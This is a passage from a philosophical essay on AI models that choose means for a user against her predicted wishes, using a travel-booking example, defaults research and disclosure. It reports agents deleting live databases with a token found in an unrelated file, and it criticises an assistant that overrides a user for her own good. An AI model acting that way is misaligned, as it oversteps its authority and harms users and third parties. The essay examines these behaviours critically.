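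The Nadia who has ignored ten warnings is a better candidate. The assistant has already tried telling her, and avoiding a suitcase is hardly an important exercise of autonomy. Pope contrasts seatbelts, which people usually leave off through habit or laziness, with dangerous sports, which can be central to someone's sense of who she is. But the harm is still too small. If Nadia also had epilepsy and had twice had a seizure after a short night, Pope's conditions might allow the assistant to book the train. Feinberg's test would not, if she understood the risk and chose voluntarily. Hard and soft paternalism give different verdicts here, but only after several changes to the story.

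Even in this case, Nadia may end up specifying the means, because the assistant would normally have to warn her first to meet Pope's fourth condition. If she replies that she wants the flight, booking the train would overrule her instruction. Hard paternalism can therefore justify choosing for a user who hasn't specified the means only if the assistant may assume, from her past behaviour, that another warning would be useless.

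The two positions are also closer than their names suggest. Feinberg first held that a person's right to govern her own life always overrides paternalistic reasons, and that even a trivial interference violates it. Pope reports that by 1988 Feinberg had conceded that such reasons always carry some weight, though rarely enough to justify interference. Pope opposes interfering to prevent minor harms, even when doing so would burden the person only slightly, because this would permit too much meddling. Both would object to the original Version B.

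### Who judges best, and what choosing teaches

One standard objection to hard paternalism is that outsiders are poor judges of another person's good. Pope illustrates it with a story from Jeremy Bentham. A countryman who has hurt his eyes by drinking visits a famous oculist, who has a glass of wine in front of him. The oculist tells him to give up drink. The countryman remarks that the oculist's own eyes don't look very good. The oculist agrees, but says he loves his bottle more than his eyes. He is an expert on eyes, but he can't learn from that expertise how much the countryman values drinking.

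Pope replies that this objection is only about probability. People usually know their own good best, but a government can draw on the experience of millions, as it does with accident statistics, and it has more time to decide than a driver in a hurry. It can also judge a choice by the person's own important interests, so it need not impose outside values.

An assistant has similar advantages because it has two years of records and no reluctance to pack. But these advantages help most when the person gives up almost nothing, as when wearing a seatbelt. Nadia gives up an evening at home, and her sleep records, like the oculist's expertise, cover only one side of the choice.

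Another objection is that people learn to choose by choosing. Mill thought it better for people to do some things themselves, even if officials would do them better, because the practice educates them. Herbert Spencer warned that shielding people from their folly would "fill the world with fools". Pope answers that practice can be excessive, as when athletes overtrain, and that people don't learn from every mistake, or are harmed too much for the lesson to be worth it. He accepts that comprehensive paternalism might stunt people, and gives the example of EPICAC XIV, the computer that makes everyone's decisions in Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Player Piano*.

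Pope's answer assumes that hard paternalism is rare. That is a fair assumption about a legislature that occasionally passes a helmet law, but an assistant may make dozens of choices for its user every day. If it made them all according to its own view of what is good for her, it would start to resemble EPICAC. The objection is stronger for some choices than for others. Nadia might learn something about what she values from deciding how to spend her Monday evenings, but she learns little from choosing a seat row.

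### Correcting only the means

Dworkin calls a paternalist weak if he would interfere only with the means people choose, and only when those means are likely to defeat their own ends. If a driver really prefers safety to convenience, a weak paternalist may make him wear a seatbelt. A strong paternalist would also correct people's ends, so he might make a motorcyclist wear a helmet even if she really prefers the feel of the wind in her hair to safety.

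The distinction between weak and strong paternalism is separate from the one between hard and soft paternalism. Conly, for example, defends a paternalism that is hard, because she would overrule informed choices, but also weak, because she would do so for the sake of the chooser's own goals.

Weak paternalism seems well suited to cases where the user has not specified the means. A user who names only a goal has apparently kept the choice of goal and left the choice of means to the assistant. If the assistant finds better means than she would have chosen, it seems to have served her goal without interfering with it.

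But people also care about methods for their own sake. Suppose a man asks his assistant to help him get a bookcase built by Saturday, and it hires a carpenter. The carpenter does a better job than the man would have, but the man had been looking forward to building it himself. Or suppose a woman asks for a cheap loan, and the assistant finds one by sending three years of her bank statements to a dozen lenders. She gets an excellent rate, but she would have accepted a higher one to keep her spending private. Cost raises the same problem, because money spent on one goal can't be spent on others. When the assistant chooses a method, it also decides how much of the user's pride, privacy or money to give up for the goal, and that is a decision about ends. Mill himself thought that a person's good is generally best served by letting him choose his own means of pursuing it.

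A mistake about means can also be hard to distinguish from an unusual end. Dworkin imagines one man who jumps out of a window because he believes he will float to the ground, and another who jumps because he thinks spontaneity is important. A weak paternalist may restrain only the first, but a passer-by could not tell them apart. Likewise, the early flight is a bad choice if Nadia wants a good night's sleep but a good one if she wants to spend Monday evening at home. Weak paternalism gives a clear answer only when a method fails by the user's own standards and she has no other reason to want it.

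### Does the need for a default justify steering?

Thaler and Sunstein have a different argument for steering people towards what is good for them, which they call libertarian paternalism. It is libertarian because it leaves every option available, and paternalistic because it aims to make people better off by their own standards. For example, an employer might enrol its staff in a pension plan unless they opt out. Thaler and Sunstein think some steering is unavoidable here, as in their cafeteria example. The employer has to treat silence as either a yes or a no, so it might as well pick the default that is better for its staff.

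The argument looks even stronger for an assistant, which has to book a particular journey, but there are still different grounds on which to choose. The employer could set the default that most of its staff would pick, set the one that is cheapest to run, or toss a coin. Nadia's assistant could book what it predicts she would choose, or it could ask her, whereas a cafeteria manager cannot consult every diner before every lunch. Asking can steer her too, because some option has to come first, but it still leaves the decision to her.

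Mill had a more careful argument of this kind. He held that taxing alcohol just to make it harder to buy is justified only if banning it would be. But a government has to raise money, and taxes on goods will make some of them too expensive for some people. He therefore thought a government should tax what people can best spare, and especially anything it considers harmful in more than very moderate amounts. On this argument, because the government has to choose what to tax, it may consider what is good for people.

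This does little to support Version B, because Mill's government needs the revenue anyway and considers people's welfare only when deciding what to tax. That is closer to using Nadia's sleep to choose between two otherwise equal flights than to booking the train despite predicting that she would choose otherwise.

### Choice engines and their critics

Sunstein has since extended his approach to AI. Sunstein (2025), in *Brave New World?*, describes "choice engines", AI systems that would help consumers choose and that the law might authorise or require. They would make up for missing information and for biases that lead people to make choices that hurt them later. Nadia's flight might be an example, since she enjoys Monday evening and suffers for it on Tuesday afternoon. Sunstein (2026), in *Liberal AI*, argues that such engines could do this while preserving autonomy and respecting dignity.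 But he warns in *Choice Engines and Paternalistic AI* that self-interested companies might use the engines to exploit people's biases, and that the AI might have biases of its own, including some that humans don't share.

Cosmos Institute's essay *Brave New Nudge*, a reply to *Liberal AI*, objects that even a well-designed and honest choice engine would threaten autonomy. Sunstein wants the engine to steer people towards what they would choose if they were well informed and unbiased. As with Gabriel's informed preferences, somebody has to decide what needs correcting, and the essay argues that the engine will do so. It might classify Nadia's love of Monday evenings at home as a failure of self-control, when she considers it one of the better things about her. She could still refuse the train, but the engine would already have classified refusing as a mistake.

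The essay also argues that people who rely on the engine will lose the ability to judge its advice. The better it performs, the more sense it makes to defer to it, and the less practice they get. It cites a 2025 study by Bastani and colleagues, in which high-school students using ChatGPT scored 48 per cent higher on practice assignments but 17 per cent lower on exams taken without it. The study supports the worry only partly, because those students were supposed to be learning the material. A traveller who never learns to compare timetables has lost much less, unless she also stops asking herself what she wants from the trip.

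Refusing help also has a drawback. In *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, Koralus (2025) describes a dilemma in which people either lose agency because complex decisions overwhelm them, or compromise their autonomy by letting others control how their choices are presented.

Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, want AI systems to support human flourishing, but they recognise that this could turn into paternalism. They distinguish "consented guidance", in which users authorise a system to align their actions with their own higher goals, from "technocratic imposition", in which someone else sets or enforces those goals. Version B would be consented guidance if Nadia had told the assistant to put her on the train before every morning meeting abroad.

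Nadia might still change her mind on a particular Monday. Mill denied that a person could sell himself into slavery, because he would be using his freedom to give it up for good. A travel setting is a far smaller matter, but Nadia's consent to it would mean much less if she could never switch it off.

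## Does it help that the choice can be undone?

Nadia can cancel the Monday train. If the ticket and the hotel are refundable, she could rebook her usual flight within minutes, so a defender of Version B can say that she still decides how she travels. The Interlisp manual defended DWIM's guesses in much the same way, on the grounds that a programmer could reverse a bad correction with UNDO.

Acting first can also save her trouble. An assistant that asks about everything interrupts her even when it would have guessed right, while one that acts and lets her reverse the result takes up her time mainly when she objects. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) suggests a similar policy for AI agents: if the earlier state can be fully restored, the agent may act and then notify the user.

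This defence assumes that Nadia would in fact reverse the bookings she doesn't want.

### From an unwanted booking to a cancelled one

She has to notice the booking in time, still be able to cancel it, think that cancelling is worth the trouble, and get back what she lost. The *effective reversibility* of a choice is the chance that all of this happens when the choice is unwanted. It can be much lower than the word "refundable" suggests, because the chances multiply:

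Effective reversibility = Pr(notices) × Pr(can cancel) × Pr(bothers) × Pr(gets it back)

Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded. Suppose, for illustration, that Nadia has a 0.6 chance of noticing in time, a 0.9 chance of then being able to cancel, and a 0.5 chance of bothering to do so. Out of 100 unwanted bookings, she notices 60, could cancel 54 and cancels 27. If cancelling always puts her back where she was, the effective reversibility is 0.27. If her usual flight has sold out in one in five of the cases where she cancels, it falls to about 0.22.

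Suppose an unwanted train leaves her worse off by the equivalent of £100, mostly because she loses the evening, and cancelling it takes £20 worth of trouble. With a refundable ticket, her average loss is about £78 rather than £20, because she still bears the full £100 in 73 cases out of 100.

That average is probably too pessimistic, since Nadia is more likely to cancel the bookings she minds most. But 40 of the 73 bookings stand because she didn't notice them in time, and she can miss a booking she would hate as easily as one she would mildly dislike.

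The assistant's designers can do most to affect whether she notices the choice and whether she bothers to undo it. The rail company and the hotel set the refund terms, and even if she could always cancel, the overall chance that she undoes the choice would rise only from 0.27 to 0.30. With a single button that cancelled the train and the hotel and rebooked the flight, the chance that she bothers might rise to 0.9, which would bring the overall chance to 0.49. If a prompt message also raised her chance of noticing to 0.95, the overall chance would be 0.77.

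### How often people keep a default

Research on defaults gives some evidence of how people behave in Nadia's position. A default is the option that takes effect if a person does nothing, and she can usually refuse it easily. In *When and why defaults influence decisions*, Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019) combined 58 datasets covering 73,675 people. Each compared people who had to opt out of something with people who had to opt in. The average effect was 0.68 standard deviations, which is medium-sized by the usual convention. For yes-or-no choices, making an option the default raised its uptake by about 27 percentage points on average. In their best-known example, countries where people must opt out of organ donation have registration rates in the high nineties, so very few people reverse the default.

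If 40 per cent of people join a scheme when they must tick a box to join, and 67 per cent stay in it when they must untick a box to leave, then the default determined whether about 27 people in every 100 were in the scheme. This 27-point difference is not the share of people who reversed the default. It also does not show which option those people preferred, because both groups faced a default.

The size of the effect is also disputed, because journals are more likely to publish studies that find one. Jachimowicz and colleagues checked for this and found that, if anything, studies with larger effects were missing. Filling in the apparent gaps raised their estimate to 0.80. *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2021), a review of many kinds of nudge, reported a similar figure of 0.62 for defaults. But *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*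 (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed that review's data with a different correction. The estimate for nudges that change how options are structured, including defaults, fell from 0.58 to 0.12, or to 0.23 using only the most precise result from each study. Both uncertainty ranges reached down to zero, and the paper called the evidence for this group undecided.

Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, also found a corrected average effect near zero for nudges as a whole, but they named defaults as an exception. They based this exception on the 2019 analysis by Jachimowicz and colleagues, so it is not independent evidence. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) points out that an average over such different studies does not give the effect of any particular intervention. Of the 58 results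 that Jachimowicz and colleagues collected, 46 were clearly positive, ten showed no clear effect and two were negative.

Defaults do seem to stick often, though we can't derive Nadia's 0.5 from these studies. Two findings by Jachimowicz and colleagues suggest that an assistant's choices might stick especially well. Defaults had stronger effects in consumer decisions, and when people saw them as a recommendation or as the status quo. Nadia may well see a booking as a recommendation if it comes from an assistant with two years of her records.

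People may also keep a default because they like it. *Emotion Beyond Bias*, a review article, reports that whether a nudge works depends on whether the person already wanted the option. This doesn't explain well why Nadia might keep the train, since she would have picked the flight. But it is a reason to be cautious about assuming that users who rarely cancel are keeping choices they don't want, since they may simply have a good assistant.

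### What an agent can take back

Whether Nadia can still cancel, and what she gets back, depends on the kind of action. According to Waghmare and Sufi, an earlier state can be restored exactly only if someone recorded it in full, whoever is undoing the action can restore it without another person's help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the change.

| Kind of action | How to undo it | What may not come back |
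|---|---|---|
| File edits | Restore a saved version | Changes that someone made after the edit |
| Purchases | Cancel, return or resell | Fees, time, and a price or seat that has gone |
| Sent messages | Delete or correct them | The reader's ignorance of what they said |
| Deleted data | Restore a backup kept somewhere else | Anything newer than the backup |
| Effects on other people | Apologise, explain or compensate | Their time, the plans they changed and perhaps their trust |

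Nadia's train booking fails two of the requirements, because the rail company and the hotel have already acted on the bookings and she needs them to issue refunds. Waghmare and Sufi would call the purchase compensable, meaning that a known further step leads to an acceptable equivalent at a limited cost. They would have the agent ask before taking such an action or stay within a budget the user has approved. By their standard, a ticket being refundable is not enough to justify booking it without asking.

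A message is harder to take back than a ticket. *Task-State Governance* (2026), a paper on agents that operate ordinary software, gives the example of sending a cancellation after a mistaken notification. But the recipient, like Sam earlier, has still seen the first message. The paper proposes that the interface mark any effects it cannot reverse, to prevent a "dangerous illusion of complete reversibility".

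Engineers have two main ways of making an agent's actions easier to undo. One is compensation, an idea from databases, in which each step has a matching step that cancels its effect. *POLAR* (2026) describes two systems of this kind. SagaLLM works out the cancelling steps when it plans a task, and STRATUS has an undo agent that keeps a stack of the actions taken and can undo them in reverse order. The other is staging, which delays the effects. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which an agent edits a shadow copy of the user's files, and its outgoing messages and requests wait in an outbox until the system has checked the task as a whole. If the task fails the check, the system discards the copy and sends nothing.

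Compensation works only if the cancelling step has the right details. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) warns that SagaLLM relies on a language model to find them, and the model may invent them. Staging helps only until the system releases the effects, and a seat may sell out while the request to buy it is in the outbox. Staging would give Nadia a chance to object only if the release waited for her as well as for the automatic check. *Revisable by Design* (2026) describes a limit that neither method removes: a system can always roll back an agent's own record of a task, but it can roll back the outside world only in part.

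Few researchers have worked on the problem. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of the 435 works it examined. These were research works, so the count is weak evidence about commercial products.

Undoing a choice can also cause harm. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a test file, made a later edit to another paragraph on behalf of a second writer, and then restored the original file from a saved copy. In all four versions of the test, this erased the second writer's edit along with the agent's. A method that merged the changes kept the later edit, but when both edits fell on the same line, it left the conflict for a person to resolve. Similarly, if Nadia has already arranged dinner with a friend in Paris on Monday evening, going back to the flight would mean cancelling.

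It can be unclear in advance whether an action is reversible. Sufi rated 148 software tools for how easily users could undo their effects, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed. Only 75 ratings matched the project's earlier draft labels, and 67 classed the tool as less reversible than the draft label had. If the people who devised the classes can differ this much, an assistant's belief that it can undo an action deserves some doubt.

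### A deletion nobody asked for

In April 2026, an AI coding agent was doing a routine task for PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental firms, when it ran into a credential mismatch that nobody had told it how to handle. According to Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing*, the agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at the company's cloud host, using an access token it had found in an unrelated file. The volume held the live database, and the host kept the backups there too, so the nine-second deletion destroyed both.

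The agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only a test environment, though a model's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence of what caused it. Jacobs, in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, reports that the only usable backup was three months old. The founder, Jer Crane, spent hours helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Jacobs describes the newer records as permanently lost, but Financial Express reports that Crane later confirmed their recovery. The lasting damage was therefore to the rental firms, which had never dealt with the agent and could not get back the time they spent on emergency manual work.

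Other users have not recovered all their data. In July, Antipov (2026) reported in *База данных уничтожена. Виноват я* that Claude Opus 5 had mistaken a live database for a test one and destroyed it, and that backups restored only part of the data.

Neither agent seems to have been protecting anyone from a bad choice, so neither was being paternalistic. But an assistant that acts for its user's good can be just as wrong about what it can undo. If it justifies acting without permission on the grounds that it can undo the action, and it turns out that it can't, it loses that justification after the harm is done.

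### Is a reversible choice only a proposal?

Suppose Nadia could cancel the train and restore the flight with one tap, at no cost. Some people would say she has no complaint, because a choice she can refuse so easily works like a proposal. If a colleague writes a reply for you and leaves it in your drafts folder, he has chosen every word, but you would hardly call him paternalistic, because you can delete it.

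But the draft does nothing unless you send it, whereas the train booking stands unless Nadia cancels it, even if she is busy, ill or looking at another screen. An English court made this distinction in *Felthouse v Bindley* (1862). An uncle offered to buy his nephew's horse and wrote that if he heard no more about it, he would consider the horse his. The nephew meant to sell but did not reply. The court held that there had been no sale, because the uncle could not require his nephew to write back to avoid one.

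Friends and assistants don't need to be as formal as contract lawyers, and few people would object if an assistant took their silence as a yes to their usual flight. The nephew's case is closer to Version A than to Version B in this respect, because his uncle correctly guessed what he wanted. In Version B, the assistant takes her silence as a yes to something it expects her to refuse.

A critic of Version B can also object that undoing the choice takes work. Suppose a neighbour repaints your front door a sensible grey while you are out, and leaves a tin of the old colour on the step. You can undo what he did, but you have to spend Saturday painting to fix a problem you didn't cause. Cancelling a train is quicker, but Nadia would still have to undo a choice she didn't make.

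Better design can deal with much of this. The assistant could do the rebooking itself, and the company that runs it could pay any fees. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, argues for a similar duty when AI guidance fails people in major decisions, such as choosing a career. Ji calls it counterfactual reparation, which means acknowledging the alternatives that the guidance closed off and repairing the loss. Missing a flight is much less serious than missing out on a career, but in both cases it seems the user should not have to repair the loss.

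Even if Nadia could cancel the booking for free and without effort, she would have a veto rather than a choice. Someone choosing a journey can consider the flight, the evening train, the first train on Tuesday or joining the meeting by video, but someone who receives a booking mostly asks herself whether it is bad enough to cancel. If cancelling takes any effort, the assistant can also leave her with a booking slightly worse than the one she would have chosen, and it will be sensible for her to keep it.

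So reversibility reduces the wrong in Version B but doesn't remove it, just as a neighbour who borrows your car without asking wrongs you less if he returns it within the hour. The proposal argument succeeds if the assistant treats silence as a refusal. It could book the flight and also hold a seat on the Monday train that lapses unless Nadia confirms it, so that she loses nothing by ignoring the held seat.

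### Many small choices

Reversibility protects users least when choices are minor, because few people would take the trouble to undo one. Suppose an assistant makes ten minor choices a day for its user, such as which shop to order from or which invitation to answer first, and one in twenty differs from what she would have picked. That comes to about 180 unwanted choices a year. If the chance that she bothers to undo one falls from 0.5 to 0.1 and the other figures from the Paris booking stay the same, the effective reversibility is about 0.05, and more than 170 of the 180 choices stand.

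This need not matter if the errors are random. If 400 small influences each push someone one step in a random direction along a line, she will typically end up about 20 steps from where she began, because most of the pushes cancel out. If they all push the same way, she ends up 400 steps away. An assistant that always follows the same view of what is good for her is closer to pushing her the same way each time. It might favour early nights, familiar shops and quiet weekends. Each choice would be defensible, but after a few years she could have a quieter life that nobody decided on.

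Ji's paper calls this *drifting*, a term from the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit. A person drifts when inertia or circumstance carries her into a major change in her life, and she *opts* when she faces the change and takes it up as her own. Ji argues that AI systems can let people seem to opt when they are in fact drifting. The difference lies in how someone came to a way of life, which may turn out happy or painful in either case. Ji is writing about single momentous decisions, but people can obviously also drift through a long run of trivial ones.

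People fall into habits without choosing them even when no assistant is involved. Nadia may have started taking early flights because a former employer refused to pay for hotels, and an assistant that nudged her out of the habit might do her a favour. That is a reason not to treat her old habits as beyond question, but it does not show that the assistant should choose the new ones. A year of unexplained train bookings would only replace one unchosen habit with another.

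By then, the choice has also become harder to undo. Suppose Nadia used to have dinner with friends on Mondays. After a year of evening trains, they have stopped inviting her, and she has come to think of Monday as a travel day. She can still cancel next week's ticket for a full refund, but she would have no dinner to go to.

Cancelling one ticket also leaves in place the rule that produced it. Ji describes an account of recourse, the ability to challenge automated decisions, on which a person must be able to reverse unfavourable decisions dependably across different circumstances, not just escape one of them. On this account, Nadia would need to be able to see that the assistant has been putting her sleep first and tell it to stop, without having to catch each booking. The assistant could also let the rule expire every few months unless she renewed it, so that her failure to object in March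 did not settle how she travelled in October.

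## Does telling the user which means were chosen answer the objection?

Nadia cannot cancel a booking, or switch off the rule behind it, unless she knows about it. A defender of Version B may therefore rely on *disclosure*, in which the assistant tells the user, before or after it acts, which means it chose, and possibly why and over which alternatives. The defender argues that Nadia has little left to complain about if the assistant is open about the train.

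### Four notices about one train

An assistant can disclose the method it chose, its reason, the alternatives it rejected and what it assumed about the user. All four of these notices would be true in Version B:

| Notice | Wording | What Nadia can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Bare | "Your travel is booked." | Look up the booking, if she thinks of it |
| Itinerary | "You're on the Monday evening train, with a hotel near the meeting." | Catch the train or cancel it |
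| Reasoned | "You're on the Monday evening train, with a hotel near the meeting. I chose it over your usual flight because you sleep badly before early flights." | Compare the journeys and dispute the reason |
| Candid | The reasoned notice, plus "I expected you to prefer the flight, but I thought the train would be better for you." | Object to the rule and tell the assistant to drop it |

The bare notice could harm Nadia. She usually flies, so she may still be at home on Monday evening when her train leaves. She could find out about the train by opening the booking. *Warning* (Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues, 2015) discusses a 2011 House of Lords report on behaviour change that accepted nudges a perceptive person could detect. That standard suits an assistant badly, because people use one to avoid checking everything themselves.

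The itinerary notice shows her which station to go to, but she will probably wonder why she isn't on her usual flight. If she wrongly assumes the flight was full, she may keep a train booking that she would have refused had she known there were seats.

With the reasoned notice, she can reply that she slept badly before those flights because the neighbours had a new baby. But she may still think the assistant booked the train because it misjudged what she wanted. She will then write back that she prefers flying, which the assistant already knew, and next month it will book the train again. She can learn only from the candid notice that the assistant predicted her choice correctly and went against it, and that she therefore needs to correct the rule it followed.

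*Transparency and nudging* (Michaelsen, 2024), a review of experiments on disclosed nudges, cites a count of nine things that such disclosures have covered. Michaelsen proposes that to protect someone's autonomy, a disclosure should tell her at least two of them: that somebody is trying to influence her, and towards what. The itinerary notice does neither. But Michaelsen was thinking of people who still have a choice to make. Nadia's assistant has already chosen for her, so she also needs to know that it expected her to disagree.

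The assistant could send any of these notices after paying, or before paying with a deadline, such as "I'll book this at six unless you object." A notice before payment lets Nadia stop the booking at no cost, as long as she reads it by six. If the notice comes after payment, she has to go through all the steps of undoing the booking.

A company can also disclose a general policy without mentioning any particular choice. In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI promised users of its own products transparency about the important rules and reasons behind its models' behaviour, and said it did this mainly by publishing the document. If a company published a rule that its assistant puts sleep first, journalists and researchers could criticise the rule, but Nadia would not learn from it that she is leaving on Monday.

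### Honesty, consent and silence

The defender can claim that the candid notice hides nothing, lets Nadia correct the booking, makes the assistant answerable for its reason, and lets the assistant treat her silence as acceptance.

Telling the user which means were chosen best answers the charge of concealment, since an assistant that does so candidly neither lies nor withholds anything. But the objection is about more than concealment. A flatmate who throws away your cigarettes and leaves an honest note has hidden nothing from you, but has still interfered with your choice to smoke.

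A notice sent afterwards can't obtain consent either, because the assistant has already acted. Nadia can then at most ratify the booking, and the law does not generally hold a principal to a ratification she gave without knowing the material facts, so the content of the notice matters a great deal. If she answers the itinerary notice with "Great, thanks", she has approved the train but not an assistant that overrules her for the sake of her sleep, because she doesn't know that it does. The same reply to the candid notice would mean much more, because she would know.

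Silence is weaker evidence of consent than a reply. If the assistant writes that it will book the train in two hours, and Nadia says nothing, she may be content, or she may be in a meeting with her phone off. Setting a deadline doesn't turn her silence into a yes, just as the uncle's letter didn't turn his nephew's silence into a sale. But if Nadia had told it last month, "If I don't answer within two hours, go ahead," her silence would count as consent because of that instruction, at least for the sort of booking she had in mind when she gave it.

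### Do people read notices?

The legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue in *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014) that laws requiring disclosure mostly fail. They say, based on evidence about loans, medical consent forms and online terms, that people often skip the notices or don't understand them, and that there are far too many to read.

Experiments on nudging also suggest that people often don't read what they are shown. In *Downstream consequences of disclosing defaults* (2021), Michaelsen and three co-authors placed an instruction in the middle of a dull task about comparing shapes, telling participants to select "Other" and type a plus sign. In the first main experiment, 248 of 663 people failed to do this, and in the second, more than half of 1,637 failed. These were online workers earning 40 cents for about four minutes, so they had reason to hurry. Nadia has more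 reason to read a message about her own trip, though she too may skim it between meetings.

Even people who see a disclosure often fail to take it in. Michaelsen's review reports several studies in which about half the participants or fewer correctly answered a simple multiple-choice question about the disclosure. In two studies by van Rookhuijzen and colleagues, about a third of participants noticed that the researchers had preselected an option. When a message pointed this out, the share rose to almost 60 per cent.

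The number of notices matters as well as their wording. An assistant that makes ten minor choices a day and explains them all will send Nadia 3,650 explanations a year, and she will soon stop reading them. She could then miss the one about the train among those about printer ink and seat rows. It would be better to give full explanations only for choices the assistant expects her to disagree with. In Version B it can easily identify these, because it has already predicted what she would choose.

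### Does disclosure weaken a default?

Suppose Nadia does read the notice. If disclosure lets people correct choices they don't want, we might expect them to opt out of a default more often when they are told about it. Loewenstein and colleagues tested this with hypothetical advance directives, forms stating what medical treatment people would want if they became too ill to say. The participants (the paper gives their number as both 758 and 1,027) were Carnegie Mellon University alumni and New York Times readers, and their average age was about 50.

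Each person received a form with answers already ticked that favored either relieving discomfort or prolonging life, and could change any of them. Some read beforehand that the form would contain defaults, while the rest found out only after completing it. Everyone then filled in a second form with nothing ticked. The figures below are averages across five treatments, such as dialysis and a feeding tube.

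| When participants learned of the default | Chose comfort after the comfort form | Chose comfort after the prolonging form | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet told | 46.9% | 30.2% | 16.7 points |
| Before choosing | 50.7% | 41.2% | 9.5 points |
| Afterwards, choosing again on a blank form | 47.3% | 36.3% | 11.0 points |

Disclosure seems to have reduced the default's influence without removing it, even though the message also told participants that other people had received the opposite form. After reading that, nobody could reasonably take the ticked boxes as advice. Most of the gap also remained on the blank form, where changing an answer took no more effort than repeating it.

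When the study asked about people's overall goal, more than 75 per cent in every group chose comfort over a longer life, regardless of which default they were given or when they learned about it. So the default changed the treatments they chose as means to their goal, but not the goal itself. An assistant that chooses means the user left open is making the kind of choice on which these participants were most easily influenced. But this pattern may not be general. Loewenstein and colleagues mention a study of real advance directives in which defaults also had a large effect on goals, and suggest that their own well-educated participants had firmer views.

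Later research finds even less effect from disclosure. *Comparing transparent and covert nudges* (Bruns, Fillon and colleagues, 2025) combined 117 results from 23 publications with 15,855 participants. On average, people followed a disclosed nudge slightly more than a hidden one, by 0.12 standard deviations (uncertainty range 0.01 to 0.23). This small advantage may not be real. Two corrections for publication bias reduced it to about zero, though a third raised it to 0.40. It also disappeared in the studies that included a group without any nudge.

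Some of the advantage may come from the disclosures themselves. In many of these experiments, the researchers wanted participants to do them a favour, such as answering extra questions without pay, and some of the disclosures were more or less requests for it. Michaelsen calls a nudge with such a disclosure a "double nudge". He cites an experiment by Paunov and colleagues in which the disclosure alone influenced people more than the default did. The reasoned notice could work the same way. A remark about Nadia's sleep informs her, but it also gives her a reason to accept the train, and she reads it after the train is booked.

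Disclosure does sometimes change what people do. In one experiment that Michaelsen reviews, it cut the share of people who gave part of a 50-cent bonus to charity from 62 to 50 per cent. If half the participants don't take in a disclosure, it can hardly change what those participants do. But he notes that in a few studies, the people who were aware of the nudge behaved much like the rest.

None of these experiments involved an assistant that had spent someone's money against her predicted wishes. About 88 per cent of the results Bruns and colleagues collected concerned defaults, nearly all tested online or in a laboratory and mostly with little at stake. Nadia has a settled habit and would lose an evening, so she might well react more strongly. The findings still undermine the defender's inference from silence. If people keep a default about as often when they know about it as when they don't,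 keeping it is poor evidence that they have considered it and agreed.

Telling people about a default only after they have chosen also slightly lowers their trust. In the first experiment of *Downstream consequences of disclosing defaults*, 415 people who had passed the attention check decided whether to fill in an extra questionnaire without pay, with "agree" already selected. Those who learned about the default only after choosing lowered their rating of the researchers' honesty and fairness from 5.53 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale. Those who had known from the start lowered theirs from 5.46 to 5.36 after a reminder. When everyone had the chance to change their answer, only 10 of the 415 did.

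### Does an explanation make people feel freer?

In *The effect of nudges on autonomy in hypothetical and real life settings*, Wachner, Adriaanse and De Ridder (2021) asked people to take a longer version of a survey for no extra money. In the largest of their three studies, 1,322 participants either made this choice for real or imagined making it. Some saw no default, some saw the longer version preselected, and some saw it preselected with an explanation of how the default works.

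Among participants who made a real choice, neither the default nor the explanation changed how free they felt. Among those who only imagined choosing, expected autonomy averaged 3.90 out of 5 with no default, 3.78 with an unexplained default and 3.69 with an explained one. Only the difference between 3.90 and 3.69 was statistically significant. The explanation therefore made neither group feel freer, and it seems to have drawn the attention of those imagining the choice to something they disliked. The result for real choices is less informative than it looks, because the default in this study did not clearly change what people chose. In the group's second study, with 454 people, the default did change choices without making people feel less free, but it was not explained to them.

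*And How Would That Make You Feel?* reports three earlier studies by the same researchers, in which people expected to feel less autonomous and more pressured under a default than when someone openly tried to persuade them. This suggests that Nadia would rather hear the case for the train than be booked on it, even if the booking were fully explained.

A user may feel free, however, even if the assistant has wronged her. If a bank moves a customer's savings into a safer account without telling her first, she may feel in charge of her money both before and after she reads the letter explaining the move.

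Information can also be of little help to people who understand it. Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Isn't Power*, argue that users of social robots may be unable to make a meaningful decision no matter how much they know, because a machine with a face and a gaze triggers social instincts that are hard to resist. They think a robot's physical presence makes this worse than with on-screen characters, so the worry applies only weakly to a travel assistant that sends text messages.

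### An honest insult

The candid notice does not remove the insult that Shiffrin sees in paternalism, and Nadia may first learn of the insult by reading the notice. A host who secretly waters down a guest's wine deceives her. If he announces to the table that he did it because she gets drunk easily, he no longer deceives her, but she may well mind the announcement more than the deception.

The wording can make this worse. In *Situating Vulnerability*, a paper on chatbots that express empathy, Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026) criticise rules that protect users by sorting them into vulnerable groups. They argue that being classified as fragile means something to the person classified, and that the label is then used to justify overriding her own account of what she needs. An assistant that tells Nadia "I chose the train because you don't cope well with early starts" makes both mistakes, by treating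 a few bad nights as a fact about her character and then using that fact against her preference.

A more tactful assistant could mention only the evidence and write, "You slept under five hours before three of your last four early flights." That would be fine if the assistant acted only because Nadia lacked this information. But if it acted because it expected her to know the facts and choose badly anyway, this explanation leaves out the part she has most reason to object to. In that case, any complete explanation would be offensive, because what the assistant did is itself offensive.

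It is still better to disclose the insult, because the user can't object to a judgment she doesn't know about. The guest can tell her host that she'll decide how much to drink, and Nadia can tell her assistant that she'll decide about early starts.

### Is the stated reason the real one?

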